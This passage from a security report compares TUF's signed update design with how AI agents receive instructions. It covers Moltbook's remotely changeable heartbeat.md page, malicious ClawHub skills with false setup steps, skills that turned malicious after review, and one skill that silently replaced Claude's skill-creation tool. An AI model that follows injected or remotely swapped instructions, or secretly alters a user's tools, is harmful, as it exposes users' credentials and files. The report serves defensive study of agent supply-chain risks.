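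An attacker steals one of the viewer team's five keys and signs a version 31 of viewer.json that lists a malicious viewer 3.3. The client rejects the file because it has only one of the three valid signatures required. Repeating the signature doesn't help, because the client counts each key only once. Even with three stolen keys, the attacker would need a snapshot that lists version 31 and a timestamp that points to that snapshot.

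Those two files may not be much of an obstacle in practice. Many repositories sign snapshots and timestamps automatically when a developer publishes, so an attacker who has three of the team's keys and can upload as the team may get both signatures without stealing anything else. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that, with automatic signing, the targets role can end up with almost full responsibility for what clients install.

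### Recovering from stolen keys

When the viewer team discovers the theft, the targets role signs a new targets.json that replaces the stolen key. If the key belonged to one of the four main roles, the root role would sign a new root.json. A new root.json must be signed by enough of the old root keys and enough of the new ones. A client that has been switched off for years downloads every intermediate version of root.json in order, so it can follow the changes from the keys it knows to the current ones. Fedora had no comparable system for replacing keys in 2008.

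Samuel and colleagues worked out, for each role, what an attacker could do with enough keys to sign for that role. In the table, "snapshot" is the role their paper calls "release".

| Roles the attacker controls | Install malicious software | Freeze the client | Mix and match files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Until another file expires | No |
| Snapshot | No | No | No |
| Targets | No | No | No |
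| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until targets or root file expires | Yes |
| Timestamp and targets | No | Until another role's file expires | No |
| Snapshot and targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until root file expires | Yes |
| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An attacker who controls the timestamp and snapshot roles can also raise the version numbers so high that, after the publisher recovers, its genuine files look like rollbacks. TUF therefore has clients delete their stored timestamps and snapshots when the root role replaces those roles' keys.

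No such recovery is possible if the attacker has enough root keys, because clients will accept any replacement keys the attacker chooses. The publisher then has to reach users by another trusted route. The specification advises assuming that the attacker has already installed malware on the affected machines.

### The work of running it

The usual complaint about TUF is that it takes too much work. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the expiring timestamps the most controversial part. If a publisher's signing system fails for a week, every user may get warnings or a broken updater. It is unclear what a client should do when a timestamp expires. If the software stops working, an attacker can disable it by cutting off the network, but if it only shows a warning, users tend to ignore it. The article recommends timestamps for critical systems with staff on call at all hours, but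 not for most open-source projects.

For large repositories, the size of the signed lists is a further problem. Kuppusamy, Diaz and Cappos (2017), in *Mercury*, found that existing defences against rollback would make each user of a busy community repository download signed lists two to three times the size of an average package. *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013, later revised) proposes adding TUF to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software, and splitting the list into 16,384 parts to reduce these downloads. It estimates that the signed lists would then add 5% to 9% to a returning user's downloads.

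PyPI's plan had still not reached production after a decade, according to EuroPython's *It's happening* (2024). It is also weaker than full TUF. Developers expect their uploads to be available at once, so PyPI would sign packages automatically with a key on its own servers. This would protect users from a hostile mirror, but not from an attacker who has broken into PyPI.

Docker, whose software packages programs into ready-to-run images, is abandoning its TUF-based signing service. Docker (2026) reports that fewer than 0.05% of image downloads from its public library use the service, which will shut down fully on 8 December 2026. Users had to switch it on themselves, so the low figure partly reflects the default setting. Docker recommends newer tools that store a signature beside each image, so publishers don't have to run a separate system. Such a signature shows who approved an image but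 doesn't by itself show that the image is the latest one.

Supporters of TUF reasonably reply that projects can reduce the work of running it. The Sigstore post suggests that projects adopt only the parts they need, such as offline root keys without timestamps, and renew any timestamps two or three times as often as necessary. Software can also do much of the routine work. Petrov (2026) describes setting up a TUF repository with one such tool, RSTUF, and *Rewriting root signing* (Kukkonen, 2024) explains how Sigstore moved to another, tuf-on-ci. Small projects may not need to run TUF themselves if specialists do it for them. One of the tools Docker recommends, for example, comes from Sigstore, which uses TUF to deliver its own trusted keys to users.

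However, software can't supply several independent people to hold the keys. In June 2026, a Thomson Reuters status page (2026) showed a TUF repository with automatic renewals where one person's signature was enough for both the root and targets roles. That repository still has expiry dates and version numbers, but an attacker who stole its single root key would defeat both.

### What TUF takes for granted

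All the checks in the example depend on the root.json that the client already had. TUF requires the updater's makers to include this file with the client, and the specification says that TUF doesn't secure first installs of arbitrary new software. Under *PEP 458*, for instance, Python's installer, pip, would come with PyPI's root file. A user who got pip from an attacker could receive the attacker's root keys with it, and every later check would succeed.

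Samuel and colleagues also assume that the publisher manages its own code securely. If someone adds malicious code to the viewer before release and three honest developers sign it without noticing, the client will install it. TUF will then help the malicious version spread by keeping clients from staying on the older, safer one.

TUF doesn't examine the files it delivers, which may be programs, packages or single text files, so it could deliver a SKILL.md without any change to its design. A successful check would show that the text was recent and that the right keyholders had approved it, but like GitHub's hashes and pins, it wouldn't show that the instructions were safe.

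Critics raised this objection for ordinary software in the public discussion of *PEP 458*. A member of Python's security response team wrote that nobody was known to have tampered with PyPI's stored files in a way that TUF would detect. Meanwhile, people were uploading malicious packages every day that were "legitimate" according to the metadata. Dower objected that the plan would neither prevent nor identify such packages.

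They were right about which attacks were common, but this is a weak argument against TUF. A break-in at PyPI could affect the users of every package at once, so it is worth preparing for even if it is rare. Malicious uploads need a different defence, in which someone decides which publishers and packages to trust. The member of the security team said that many organisations were already adopting one such defence, a private copy of the index containing only packages they had selected.

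## Moltbook and the page its agents fetch and follow every four hours

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote there while people mostly watch. The site sends instructions to agents much as a software updater sends programs to computers, but without any of TUF's checks.

Users joined by sending their agent a link to a skill file on Moltbook's site and asking it to follow the instructions there. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) described the process in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, two days after the launch. The agent registered an account, received an API key (a secret string that identified it to the site) and gave the user a link to claim the account. The user then confirmed ownership by posting publicly on X.

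The skill also set up a recurring task. OpenClaw has a scheduler called the heartbeat, which wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to work through a checklist stored on the user's computer. An agent following the skill added an item to that checklist. If at least four hours had passed since its last visit to Moltbook, the agent was to fetch a page called heartbeat.md from Moltbook's site "and follow it", then record the time.

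The installation commands also saved a copy of heartbeat.md on the user's computer, but the recurring task used the online version. A user who read every installed file had therefore read only the instructions as they stood on the day of installation.

### The power of whoever controls the page

Users who joined Moltbook meant their agents to take instructions about using a social network. But the recurring task didn't restrict the instructions to that purpose, so whoever controlled the page could also give the agents unrelated instructions. Willison wrote that users had "better hope" the site's owner never "rug pulls" (betrays the people who trusted it) or suffers a break-in. *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, by the security lab Irregular, also says that a maintainer, or an attacker who had taken over the maintainer's channel, could push new instructions to all connected agents.

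Moltbook's owners changed the instructions often, and for ordinary reasons. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) compared 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files from 30 January to 5 March. They found six changes and measured what agents did before and after each.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limits on commenting | None visible |
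| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Median wait for a post's first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds |
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent fell by 88% |
| 14 February | Rule against promoting cryptocurrency in the main forum | Daily cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83% |
| 25 February | Puzzle to solve before a post appears; looser rules on following other agents | Daily posts rose by 160% |
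| About 1 March | New checklist, with a rule against posting just because time has passed | Daily posts fell by 48% |

Some of these effects are weak evidence that agents obeyed the text. Moltbook's server rejects posts that come too soon, so posting limits can restrict even an agent that ignores them. Cryptocurrency's share of posts in the main forum fell only from 40.5% to 35.7% in February, because other posts were declining too. The March change is better evidence because it consisted mainly of new wording, but the researchers had only four days of data after it.

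They also found that agents mostly ignored advice in the skill file, such as upvoting good posts, until it became a step in the fetched checklist. The share of comments with upvotes then rose slightly, from 4.4% to 4.8%. Still, the results suggest that the owner could change the behaviour of many agents by editing a page, without their users installing anything.

### The encrypted connection and the version number

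The agent fetched the page over HTTPS, which encrypts the connection. The server presents a certificate showing that it controls Moltbook's domain name, and the encryption stops anyone in between, such as the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, from altering the page. But the certificate doesn't show who wrote the page, whether the owner approved it or how old it is.

ClawHub, a public registry for OpenClaw skills, has a copy of the skill's text in *Moltbook*. The copy mentions no signature, hash, pin or expiry date, and the recurring task doesn't include asking the user to approve a changed page. Its main security warning is that agents must never send the API key to another site. That helps protect the user's Moltbook account, but not the files and other accounts that the agent can reach. Adding a check to heartbeat.md wouldn't help much, because anyone who replaced the page could leave the check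 out.

The skill file has version numbers, and Zerhoudi and colleagues refer to version 1.11.0, from 25 February. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *moltbook* (2026), an automated audit of a repackaged copy, found that the copy's heartbeat file had agents check for new versions and overwrite their local skill files without the user reviewing the new text. So the version number helped agents accept changes. Unlike TUF's signed version numbers, it doesn't protect against rollback, because an attacker who can change the file can also change the number.

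### The update attacks applied to the loop

The attacks TUF was designed to resist would all work against this loop in some form. This is an inference from the design, not from reported events.

Because Moltbook's loop has no signatures, taking control of the web server is equivalent to stealing a signing key. An attacker could do this by breaking into the server, the hosting account or the account that manages the domain name, and could then serve any instructions. TUF limits the damage from a stolen online key, but Moltbook's single online server controls everything the loop delivers.

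Regaining control of the server might not end the attack. Irregular points out that an OpenClaw agent can edit its own heartbeat checklist, so a malicious instruction can become a lasting task. Restoring the genuine page wouldn't remove that task. Moltbook also has nothing like TUF's offline root keys, which agents could use to determine which source to trust after a break-in.

An attacker who controls the server has little need for a rollback, because new malicious instructions would do more harm than old genuine ones. Rollbacks matter more if someone can only replay old pages. Many websites also use another company to deliver stored copies of their pages, and a fault there could send agents an old version. An agent that received February's checklist in March would have gone back to posting without the new rule against needless posts. The task doesn't include comparing the page with any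 earlier one.

The agent also couldn't tell a freeze attack from a period without changes. After each visit, it records when it fetched the page, so the record stays current however old the instructions are.

Mix-and-match problems could arise even without an attacker. Moltbook's instructions are spread over several files, and it has no equivalent of TUF's snapshot to tie their versions together. An agent that joined in January and kept its original skill file could fetch the March checklist, which relied on a part of the site's interface that didn't exist in January.

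### The exposed database

Within days of the launch, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the site's public code contained a database key. Such keys can be safe to publish when rules limit what they can do, but Moltbook hadn't set up those rules. The database held API keys for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, some of which contained keys for other services. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported the same flaw, which the researcher Jameson O'Reilly had found independently. Moltbook's founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code.

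An attacker with an agent's API key could post as that agent but couldn't run commands on its owner's computer. Editing existing posts was more dangerous, because agents read them during their regular visits. Wiz confirmed that this was possible by changing a live post. It did not report being able to change heartbeat.md, which may have been stored elsewhere.

Moltbook responded quickly, closing the last hole 3 hours and 12 minutes after Wiz first made contact on 31 January. But if an attacker had controlled heartbeat.md for those three hours, and agents' visits were spread evenly over time, roughly three in four agents on the four-hour schedule would have fetched the attacker's version. On the later 30-minute schedule, all of them would have.

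It is hard to say how many agents that would have been. Moltbook advertised 1.5 million, but Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them, and many accounts may have belonged to scripts that never ran the loop.

### Attacks through posts, and none known through the page

Nobody appears to have documented an attack through heartbeat.md itself. The known attacks came through the posts that the page sent agents to read.

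Researchers at the security company Zenity published posts designed to get agents to open a harmless link. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports that the link received visits from more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries in less than a week. Zenity treats the number as a lower bound because posts usually disappeared from view within minutes. An internet address doesn't always correspond to one agent, but the experiment shows that many agents acted on text from strangers.

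In *When Agents Talk* (2026), the company 10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from the first seventeen days, and a security expert reviewed the posts it flagged as malicious. Malicious posts made up 1.48% of the total and included attempts to get agents to install untrusted skills. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who included comments and used a different automatic method, put the malicious share at 7.2%. Neither figure measures how many agents did what the malicious posts asked.

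A signature on heartbeat.md wouldn't have stopped these attacks, because the genuine page sent agents to the posts. Irregular supports signed skills but notes that signing doesn't address this stream of untrusted text. The risk is greater because heartbeats run unsupervised. When a user asks an agent to look something up, the answer often comes with a source the user can judge. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) argues that an agent may store what it reads during a heartbeat in its long-term memory without the source, and later present it as its own knowledge.

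No attacks through the page are known, but that is only weak evidence that none happened. Zerhoudi and colleagues had 12 archived copies of heartbeat.md from a five-week period. An always-on agent that switched to the 30-minute schedule in February would have fetched the page about 1,400 times in those weeks. A malicious version that was online for an hour, or that the server sent only to certain agents, could easily be missing from the archive.

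### A new owner

Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook and hiring its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). The sale gave control of the page to a company that existing users hadn't chosen when they joined. There is no sign that Meta has misused it, but the recurring task would have had agents fetch and follow the page no matter who bought Moltbook.

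Users did get a chance to reconsider. *Meta Acquires Moltbook* (2026), a blog post, quotes a user's account that Meta cancelled all API keys and required owners to verify themselves and accept new terms before getting new ones. But the skill's command for downloading heartbeat.md doesn't use an API key, so an agent with a cancelled key could presumably still fetch the page and follow it. DigitalToday reports that the new terms make users fully responsible for what their agents do, which could include actions an agent took because Meta had changed a page.

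### ClawHub's warning and the case for the design

ClawHub's automated scan marked its copy of the skill as suspicious. The scan correctly identified the main problem, which is that the operator could change agents' behaviour by editing the hosted documents. It recommended restricting the periodic visits or requiring approval for them, and asking the publisher for a fixed, versioned package.

But OpenClaw's scanner rated another copy on ClawHub "benign" with high confidence, even though it too had agents fetch remote files periodically. For a third copy, ClawHub's *Molt Skills* again flagged the recurring task. Users who joined the way Moltbook suggested, by sending their agent a link, never visited ClawHub and wouldn't have seen any warning. Pinning the registry's version 0.1.0 wouldn't have helped either, because the pinned text still sent the agent to the live page.

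The design does have advantages. It needs no special installer and works with any agent that can fetch a page on a schedule. Moltbook could change its interface, add limits or discourage spam without asking thousands of people to reinstall anything. Corrections could also reach agents within hours, which matters because slow updates are a security risk too.

A browser also runs whatever code a website sends on each visit, but it keeps that code away from most of the user's files and other accounts. An OpenClaw agent may have access to all of them, so letting a site change the agent's instructions is much riskier than letting it change the code a browser runs.

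Moltbook could also have let users approve changes to the instructions while keeping most of the convenience. Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes in five weeks, so an agent that asked its user only when the instructions changed would have asked about six times. Some users would have approved without reading, but they would at least have known that the instructions had changed.

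## Malicious skills on ClawHub and the problem of first install

Moltbook's users chose to trust one website, but someone looking for a skill in a public registry usually has to choose between strangers. In early 2026, ClawHub did little to help users make that choice. Snyk (2026) reported on 5 February that anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill there. Nobody reviewed skills before they appeared, and publishers didn't sign them.

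OpenClaw didn't put skills in a sandbox by default, so each one had the agent's full access to the user's files and stored passwords. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, concludes that an installed skill has complete control over the agent's identity, because it can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to.

### The February campaign

Around the end of January, Oren Yomtov of the security company Koi had an OpenClaw agent audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, and checked its findings. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 341 of them were malicious and that 335 apparently belonged to a single campaign.

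The attackers disguised the skills as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers and automatic updaters. Another 29 had names that resembled ClawHub's own. The skills' documentation looked professional and often ran to hundreds of lines. In a section on setup, the attackers claimed that the skill needed another program, which was actually malware that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. They hosted the malware on other websites, so the skill contained only the instructions for getting it. Guo and colleagues later examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found a false prerequisite of this kind in 607 of them.

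Legitimate skills often need other software too, so the request fitted the task, and a model would have struggled to reject it from the text alone. The attackers also addressed some of the steps to the user, who could have followed them even if the agent ignored every injected instruction.

The Chinese security company Antiy dates the first malicious upload to 27 January. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* lists 386 malicious skills uploaded by seven accounts on 31 January, 354 of them by a single account. Koi published its findings the next day, and by 3 February the maintainers had manually removed many of the skills.

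Nobody knows how many people the campaign harmed. Antiy found 60 malicious skills still online on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads between them. But publishers can inflate download counts, and some people who downloaded a skill may never have followed the setup steps.

### Flawed skills and malicious skills

Koi raised its count of malicious skills to 824 on 16 February, more than double its earlier figure. ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills by then, so the malicious share of the registry had fallen.

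Antiy's figure of 1,184 is from 5 February, eleven days before Koi's 824. It is higher mainly because Antiy counted every malicious package that had ever been on ClawHub, including those already removed. Only 12 accounts had uploaded them, and two of those accounts uploaded 90%.

Snyk also searched ClawHub's history and the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh in early February, and reported far fewer malicious skills than Antiy did. Its scanners found at least one "critical" problem in 534 of 3,984 skills, and its staff confirmed by hand that 76 were malicious. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues say that 76 is an undercount in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Snyk's fuller account. They counted each skill once however many versions it had, while Antiy may have counted versions separately, which could explain part of the gap.

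A skill with a critical problem isn't necessarily malicious. The most common critical problem was a download from a suspicious-looking source, which the scanners found in 10.9% of ClawHub skills. Snyk also reported that 1,467 skills had a flaw, such as careless handling of passwords. In the headline of its February post, Snyk called these "1467 Malicious Payloads" and put prompt injection at 36%, but the post's own table gives 2.6% for ClawHub. The February post also reports that 10.9% of ClawHub skills contained passwords or keys, while the fuller account reports 0.7%.

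Two academic studies covered different registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which index skills from public GitHub repositories. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported vulnerabilities in 26.1% of the 31,132 skills it analysed. The 31,132 were left from 42,447 collected in December 2025, after the removal of duplicates, very short skills and others that couldn't be used. The study counted deliberate malice, careless code and patterns that might enable harm as vulnerabilities, because its scanner couldn't reliably tell them apart. In a smaller sample, skills for security testing had the highest rate, 67.4%, partly because their legitimate work resembles an attack.

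In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish malicious skills from those that were merely flawed. They collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 and found suspicious patterns in 4,287. They ran each of these in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and keys, and recorded which files it opened and what it sent out. Two researchers then examined the 762 skills that did something suspicious and confirmed that 157 were malicious. A single actor had made 54.1% of the 157, mostly by imitating known brands. The registries removed all 157, but there may have been more, since the researchers didn't run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern and stopped each run after 60 seconds.

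*ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues at the OpenClaw Foundation and the chip company NVIDIA, gives later figures from ClawHub's own automated review. On 31 May, the review rated 206 of 67,453 skills malicious and another 25,504 suspicious. The researchers warn against treating these ratings as the truth, because a language model made them and no person checked most of them.

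| Source | Date | Skills examined | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | December 2025 | 31,132 on two other registries | 8,126 with a vulnerability | 26.1% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | January 2026 | 98,380 on the same two registries | 157 confirmed malicious | 0.16% |
| Koi | 1 February 2026 | 2,857, all of ClawHub | 341 malicious | 11.9% |
| Snyk | Early February 2026 | 3,984, mostly from ClawHub | 534 with a critical problem | 13.4% |
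| Snyk | Early February 2026 | The same 3,984 | 76 confirmed malicious | 1.9% |
| Antiy | 5 February 2026 | ClawHub's whole history | 1,184 malicious packages | Unknown |
| Koi | 16 February 2026 | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 malicious | Under 8% |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May 2026 | 67,453 on ClawHub | 206 rated malicious | 0.3% |

Someone who picked ten skills at random from ClawHub on 1 February would have had a 1 − (1 − 0.119)¹⁰ ≈ 72% chance of getting at least one malicious skill. At the rate Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed on the other registries, the chance would be about 1.6%. Real users don't pick at random, so neither number is the risk that anyone faced. But the comparison suggests that the danger depends heavily on the registry and the week, and that a few attackers can change it quickly.

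### Authentic files from unknown publishers

The malicious skills in the February campaign were authentic, in that users received exactly what the publisher had uploaded. Their hashes would have matched, and the attackers could have signed them. TUF would also have accepted them, including those with misspelled names, because each was the authentic skill of that name.

Users had no good reason to trust the publisher. This is the problem of first install, when an agent accepts a capability from a source it has no earlier reason to trust. When an update arrives, the software can at least check that it comes from the same publisher as the installed version, but a first install has no earlier version to compare with. If the publisher is malicious, later checks only confirm that the updates come from the same attacker.

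A user browsing ClawHub could see a skill's name, description, download count and publisher account. The attackers wrote the names and descriptions themselves. They could inflate the download counts, and they could get an acceptable account in a week.

*The sorry state of skill distribution*, by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, describes a case in which knowing the publisher helps. Anthropic's official skills for office documents include a script that does something highly suspicious, most likely to get around a restriction in the environment where Anthropic runs its own agent. Someone who trusts Anthropic can reasonably accept that explanation, but would have little reason to accept it if an unknown account had uploaded the same script.

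### User reports and scanners

OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, quickly added a way to report skills. ClawHub now automatically hides a skill once three users have reported it. Antiy considered this necessary but far from sufficient. Reporting depends on someone noticing the problem, possibly after installing the skill. Three hostile accounts could presumably also use it to hide a legitimate skill.

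ClawHub also began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files with about seventy antivirus engines. VirusTotal (2026) describes an additional step in which one of Google's language models reads the whole skill and summarises what it does rather than what its author claims. According to Penligent, ClawHub can approve skills with a clean result automatically, label suspicious ones and block malicious ones. It rescans active skills every day.

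Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) lists three further checks: a search for dangerous code, a search for injected instructions and an assessment by another language model. Tencent judged that together they could stop crude attacks like the February campaign. More careful attackers still got through. Unit 42's *OpenClaw’s Skill Marketplace and the Emerging AI Supply Chain Threat* describes malicious skills that passed the automated scanners and then stole credentials or committed financial fraud.

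*How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (VirusTotal, October 2026) helps explain why scanning is hard. VirusTotal analysed 35,878 skills that people had submitted and classified 6,637 (18.5%) as malicious. That share isn't an estimate for any registry, because people are more likely to submit files they already suspect. Of the malicious skills, 62% contained no malicious code. Those attacks consisted entirely of instructions in ordinary language, so a scanner that looks for known malicious code would have found nothing.

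Only 90 of the 6,637 skills, or 1.4%, concealed the malicious instruction from a human reader. VirusTotal says that in most of the others, a reviewer who opened the files could see it, though the attacker might have made it look routine. Reading a skill before installing it is therefore worthwhile, but the reader still has to recognise that a plausible instruction is malicious. These figures also leave out any skill deceptive enough to fool VirusTotal.

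Scanners also often disagree. Koc and colleagues compared VirusTotal with a set of fixed rules for suspicious code and text and with SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions. Of the 35,600 skills that at least one of the three flagged, all three flagged only 468. The researchers say this is because each scanner looks for different things, and they cite as evidence that VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills rated malicious and SkillSpector only 6.8%. But SkillSpector had no result for 192 of those 206 skills and flagged the other 14, so the comparison is unfair. The wider disagreement is still large enough that a registry shouldn't rely on one scanner.

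False alarms are a problem even for a good scanner when few skills are malicious. Suppose 0.3% of skills are malicious, and a scanner catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 skills, it would flag about 28 of the 30 malicious skills and about 498 harmless ones. Roughly one warning in eighteen would be correct, and users would soon ignore the warnings.

Trail of Bits got malicious skills past ClawHub's scanning and four other scanners, and concluded that no automated scan can reliably detect them. It recommends that organisations avoid public marketplaces for sensitive work and keep their own catalogues of skills from known sources. It also recommends pinning each skill to a specific version and controlling who can add or update one. It credits ClawHub with limiting the types of file a skill can contain, which rules out some attacks with little inconvenience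 to honest publishers.

ClawHub doesn't appear to have replied directly in public, but Koc and colleagues had already made the case for scanning in May. They agree that a single scanner shouldn't decide whether to allow a skill. They propose combining several, showing users the evidence behind each rating and having people judge the disputed cases. They argue that running a skill in a sandbox and watching what it does would be the most accurate method, but expensive for a whole registry. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, whose employer sells security tools, add that many of today's malicious skills would never reach users if registries held back skills with critical findings until someone had reviewed them.

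Scanning makes a public registry safer because most known malicious skills come from a few large, repetitive campaigns, and scanners are good at catching hundreds of near copies. But a carefully prepared skill may still pass, so a clean scan is a poor reason to give a stranger's skill access to email and passwords.

### Verified publishers and curated catalogues

Information about the publisher can reveal attacks that a scan of the files misses. In Koc and colleagues' data, 50 of the 206 skills that ClawHub's review rated malicious had no flags from any of the three scanners. The review based those verdicts on other evidence, such as where the skill came from and the registry's moderation records.

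Even simple account rules might have slowed the February campaign. If ClawHub had limited new accounts to five skills a day, the account that uploaded 354 skills on 31 January would have needed 71 days. An attacker could open more accounts, but each would have to be a week old. A registry could also require proof of identity, which would make it harder to impersonate well-known brands and easier to keep out publishers it had already banned.

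Verifying a publisher's identity doesn't show that the publisher is honest or careful. ClawHub's review rated one skill suspicious even though a known OpenClaw maintainer had published it. The skill controlled a television device, as described, but it also accepted commands through channels that the author hadn't properly disclosed. Koc and colleagues regard it as a genuine skill with poor disclosure. A good record over several years would be better evidence than a verified name, but new publishers don't have such a record, and an attacker can take over the account of a publisher who does.

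A curated catalogue goes further, because someone decides which skills to include. Snyk's scanners found no critical problems in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, but this seems to be weak evidence for curation. Those skills were on the list because they were popular, and Snyk had tuned its scanners to avoid false alarms on widely used skills. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn against treating popularity as a sign of safety, since they saw malicious skills with many downloads.

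The main objection to catalogues is the work of reviewing the skills. By early February, people were publishing more than 500 skills a day on the registries Snyk watched. If a careful review took 15 minutes, keeping up would require 125 hours of reading a day, or about 16 full-time reviewers. A public registry could hardly do this without charging publishers or making them wait, and either would take away some of the openness that attracted them.

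An organisation has a much easier job because it has to review only the skills its staff use. One person could review 50 skills, at an hour each, in little more than a week. Trail of Bits publishes a curated collection of skills, and Anthropic lets organisations manage the plugins available to their users. Individuals can also rely on a curated catalogue, but they then have to trust whoever runs it.

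That is still a large improvement, because a user can investigate one curator much more easily than hundreds of publishers. The curator also has a reputation to lose and can develop the expertise to spot a false setup step. But the approval covers only the text the curator read, and a publisher may change a skill the day after its review.

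## Skills and plugins that changed after they were approved

Publishers can change a skill after it has been reviewed, which creates what programmers call a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. In this kind of flaw, a program checks something and uses it later, after someone has changed it. The gap between the check and the use is often a fraction of a second in ordinary software, but it can last months for a skill, because a registry or a user approves the skill once and the agent reads it again for each new task.

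### A test skill that relied on an outside page

The Hacker News (2026) describes a June 2026 test in which the security firm AIR checked how far a skill could spread if the dangerous part wasn't in the skill itself. AIR wrote a skill that used Stitch, a Google design tool, to build landing pages, which are web pages that advertise a product. It submitted the skill to a GitHub marketplace that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so anyone who looked up the skill saw a popular, established project. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

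The skill sent agents to a website for Stitch's documentation. AIR owned the address, but at first it led to Google's real documentation. AIR ran scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those that skills.sh uses on the skill. All of them rated it safe, but they examined only the files in its folder. After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that had agents download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

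From those messages, AIR counted about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. The Hacker News notes that nobody has independently confirmed the number, and that AIR was promoting its own skill marketplace in the same report. Even an accurate count could overstate the number of people, since some may have had several agents. AIR also says it could have taken full control of every agent. That would depend on how each user had set up the agent, because one confined to a single folder would expose much less.

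For *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026), a software developer, searched the public record and found AIR's submission, the marketplace's review and the skill itself on GitHub. The skill file was still available there on 23 September, three months after AIR's report. It contained no malicious code, and most of it was advice that a careful author might have written for any new tool. Only the web address was wrong, and a reviewer would have had to know where Google hosts Stitch to catch it. The public record therefore documents AIR's method well, but not its numbers.

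According to The Hacker News, Anthropic had already warned in its documentation about skills that fetch outside pages, because the pages can change after someone has vetted the skill.

### Copied skills that turned malicious

Within weeks, a real attacker exploited a similar gap. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that on 2 July 2026 someone created a GitHub organisation with almost the same name as Paperclip, a popular AI tool. The attacker copied Paperclip's entire source code into it, including the skills. By 5 July, the copied skills were on skills.sh, with text identical to the originals.

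On 11 July, the attacker added a setup document to the skills, with instructions for agents to download and run a program. The program searched the computer for passwords and for keys to cloud services, databases and code repositories, then sent what it found to the attacker. Each skill's main file, SKILL.md, still described legitimate tasks, so a user who read only that file would probably have noticed nothing wrong. An agent opened the setup document only when it needed to install or start Paperclip.

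The skills ranked eighth on skills.sh's list of trending skills that same day, and they were still trending when Zenity found them late on 1 August. GitHub and Vercel, which runs skills.sh, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report. The attacker had also published two malicious packages on PyPI in July. People who watch PyPI for malware found the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, while the skills stayed up for three weeks after they became malicious.

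News reports gave the campaign's size as 1.7 million, which TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* called downloads in its headline. According to Zenity, the figure is the total of the installation counts that skills.sh displayed for all the skills in the family. It isn't a count of people or computers. Individual skills showed counts near 300,000, and six had appeared on the trending list. If installing the set raised all six counters at once, 1.7 million would represent about 283,000 installations of the whole set.

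The number of victims could be much lower still. Some companies' automated systems may reinstall their skills for every job, and the attacker may have inflated the counters. An agent that never opened the setup document also wouldn't have run the program that way. Zenity doesn't know how many people the campaign harmed.

The dates suggest that the attackers' patience mattered less than The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* implies when it describes them waiting for downloads to pile up before they struck. On 11 July, the trending list showed 46,600 installations across the six skills. Even if the skills had gained that many on each of the seven days from 5 July, the total would have been about 326,000, less than a fifth of the final figure.

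Most of the counted installations must therefore have come after the skills turned malicious. Those users received the malicious text in their first version, so a tool on their computers that compared each update with the installed copy would have had no earlier copy to check against. The harmless first week mainly gave the attacker a chance to get the skills listed and ranked highly in the registry. If the registry had reviewed the change on 11 July, it could have protected far more people than any check on users' computers.

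Removing the listings didn't remove copies already installed, which users have to delete by hand. The Next Web also reports that Zenity found skills that altered other things on the user's machine. One had the agent replace Claude's built-in tool for creating skills with an imitation, without telling the user. A registry can't detect that kind of change by monitoring its own files, because the change happens only on the user's computer.

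Zenity has a commercial interest in the story because it sells security for agents. It announced the research (Zenity, 2026) together with a free service that runs skills in a contained environment to see what they do. However, the removals by Vercel and GitHub support its main finding.

### Publishers who lose their repositories

In Zenity's case, the attacker owned the imitation from the start. People who install a genuine skill face the same danger if someone takes over its publisher's account. Registries often identify a skill by its repository address, so whoever controls that address can publish as the original author. Existing users may then receive the new owner's text when they update.

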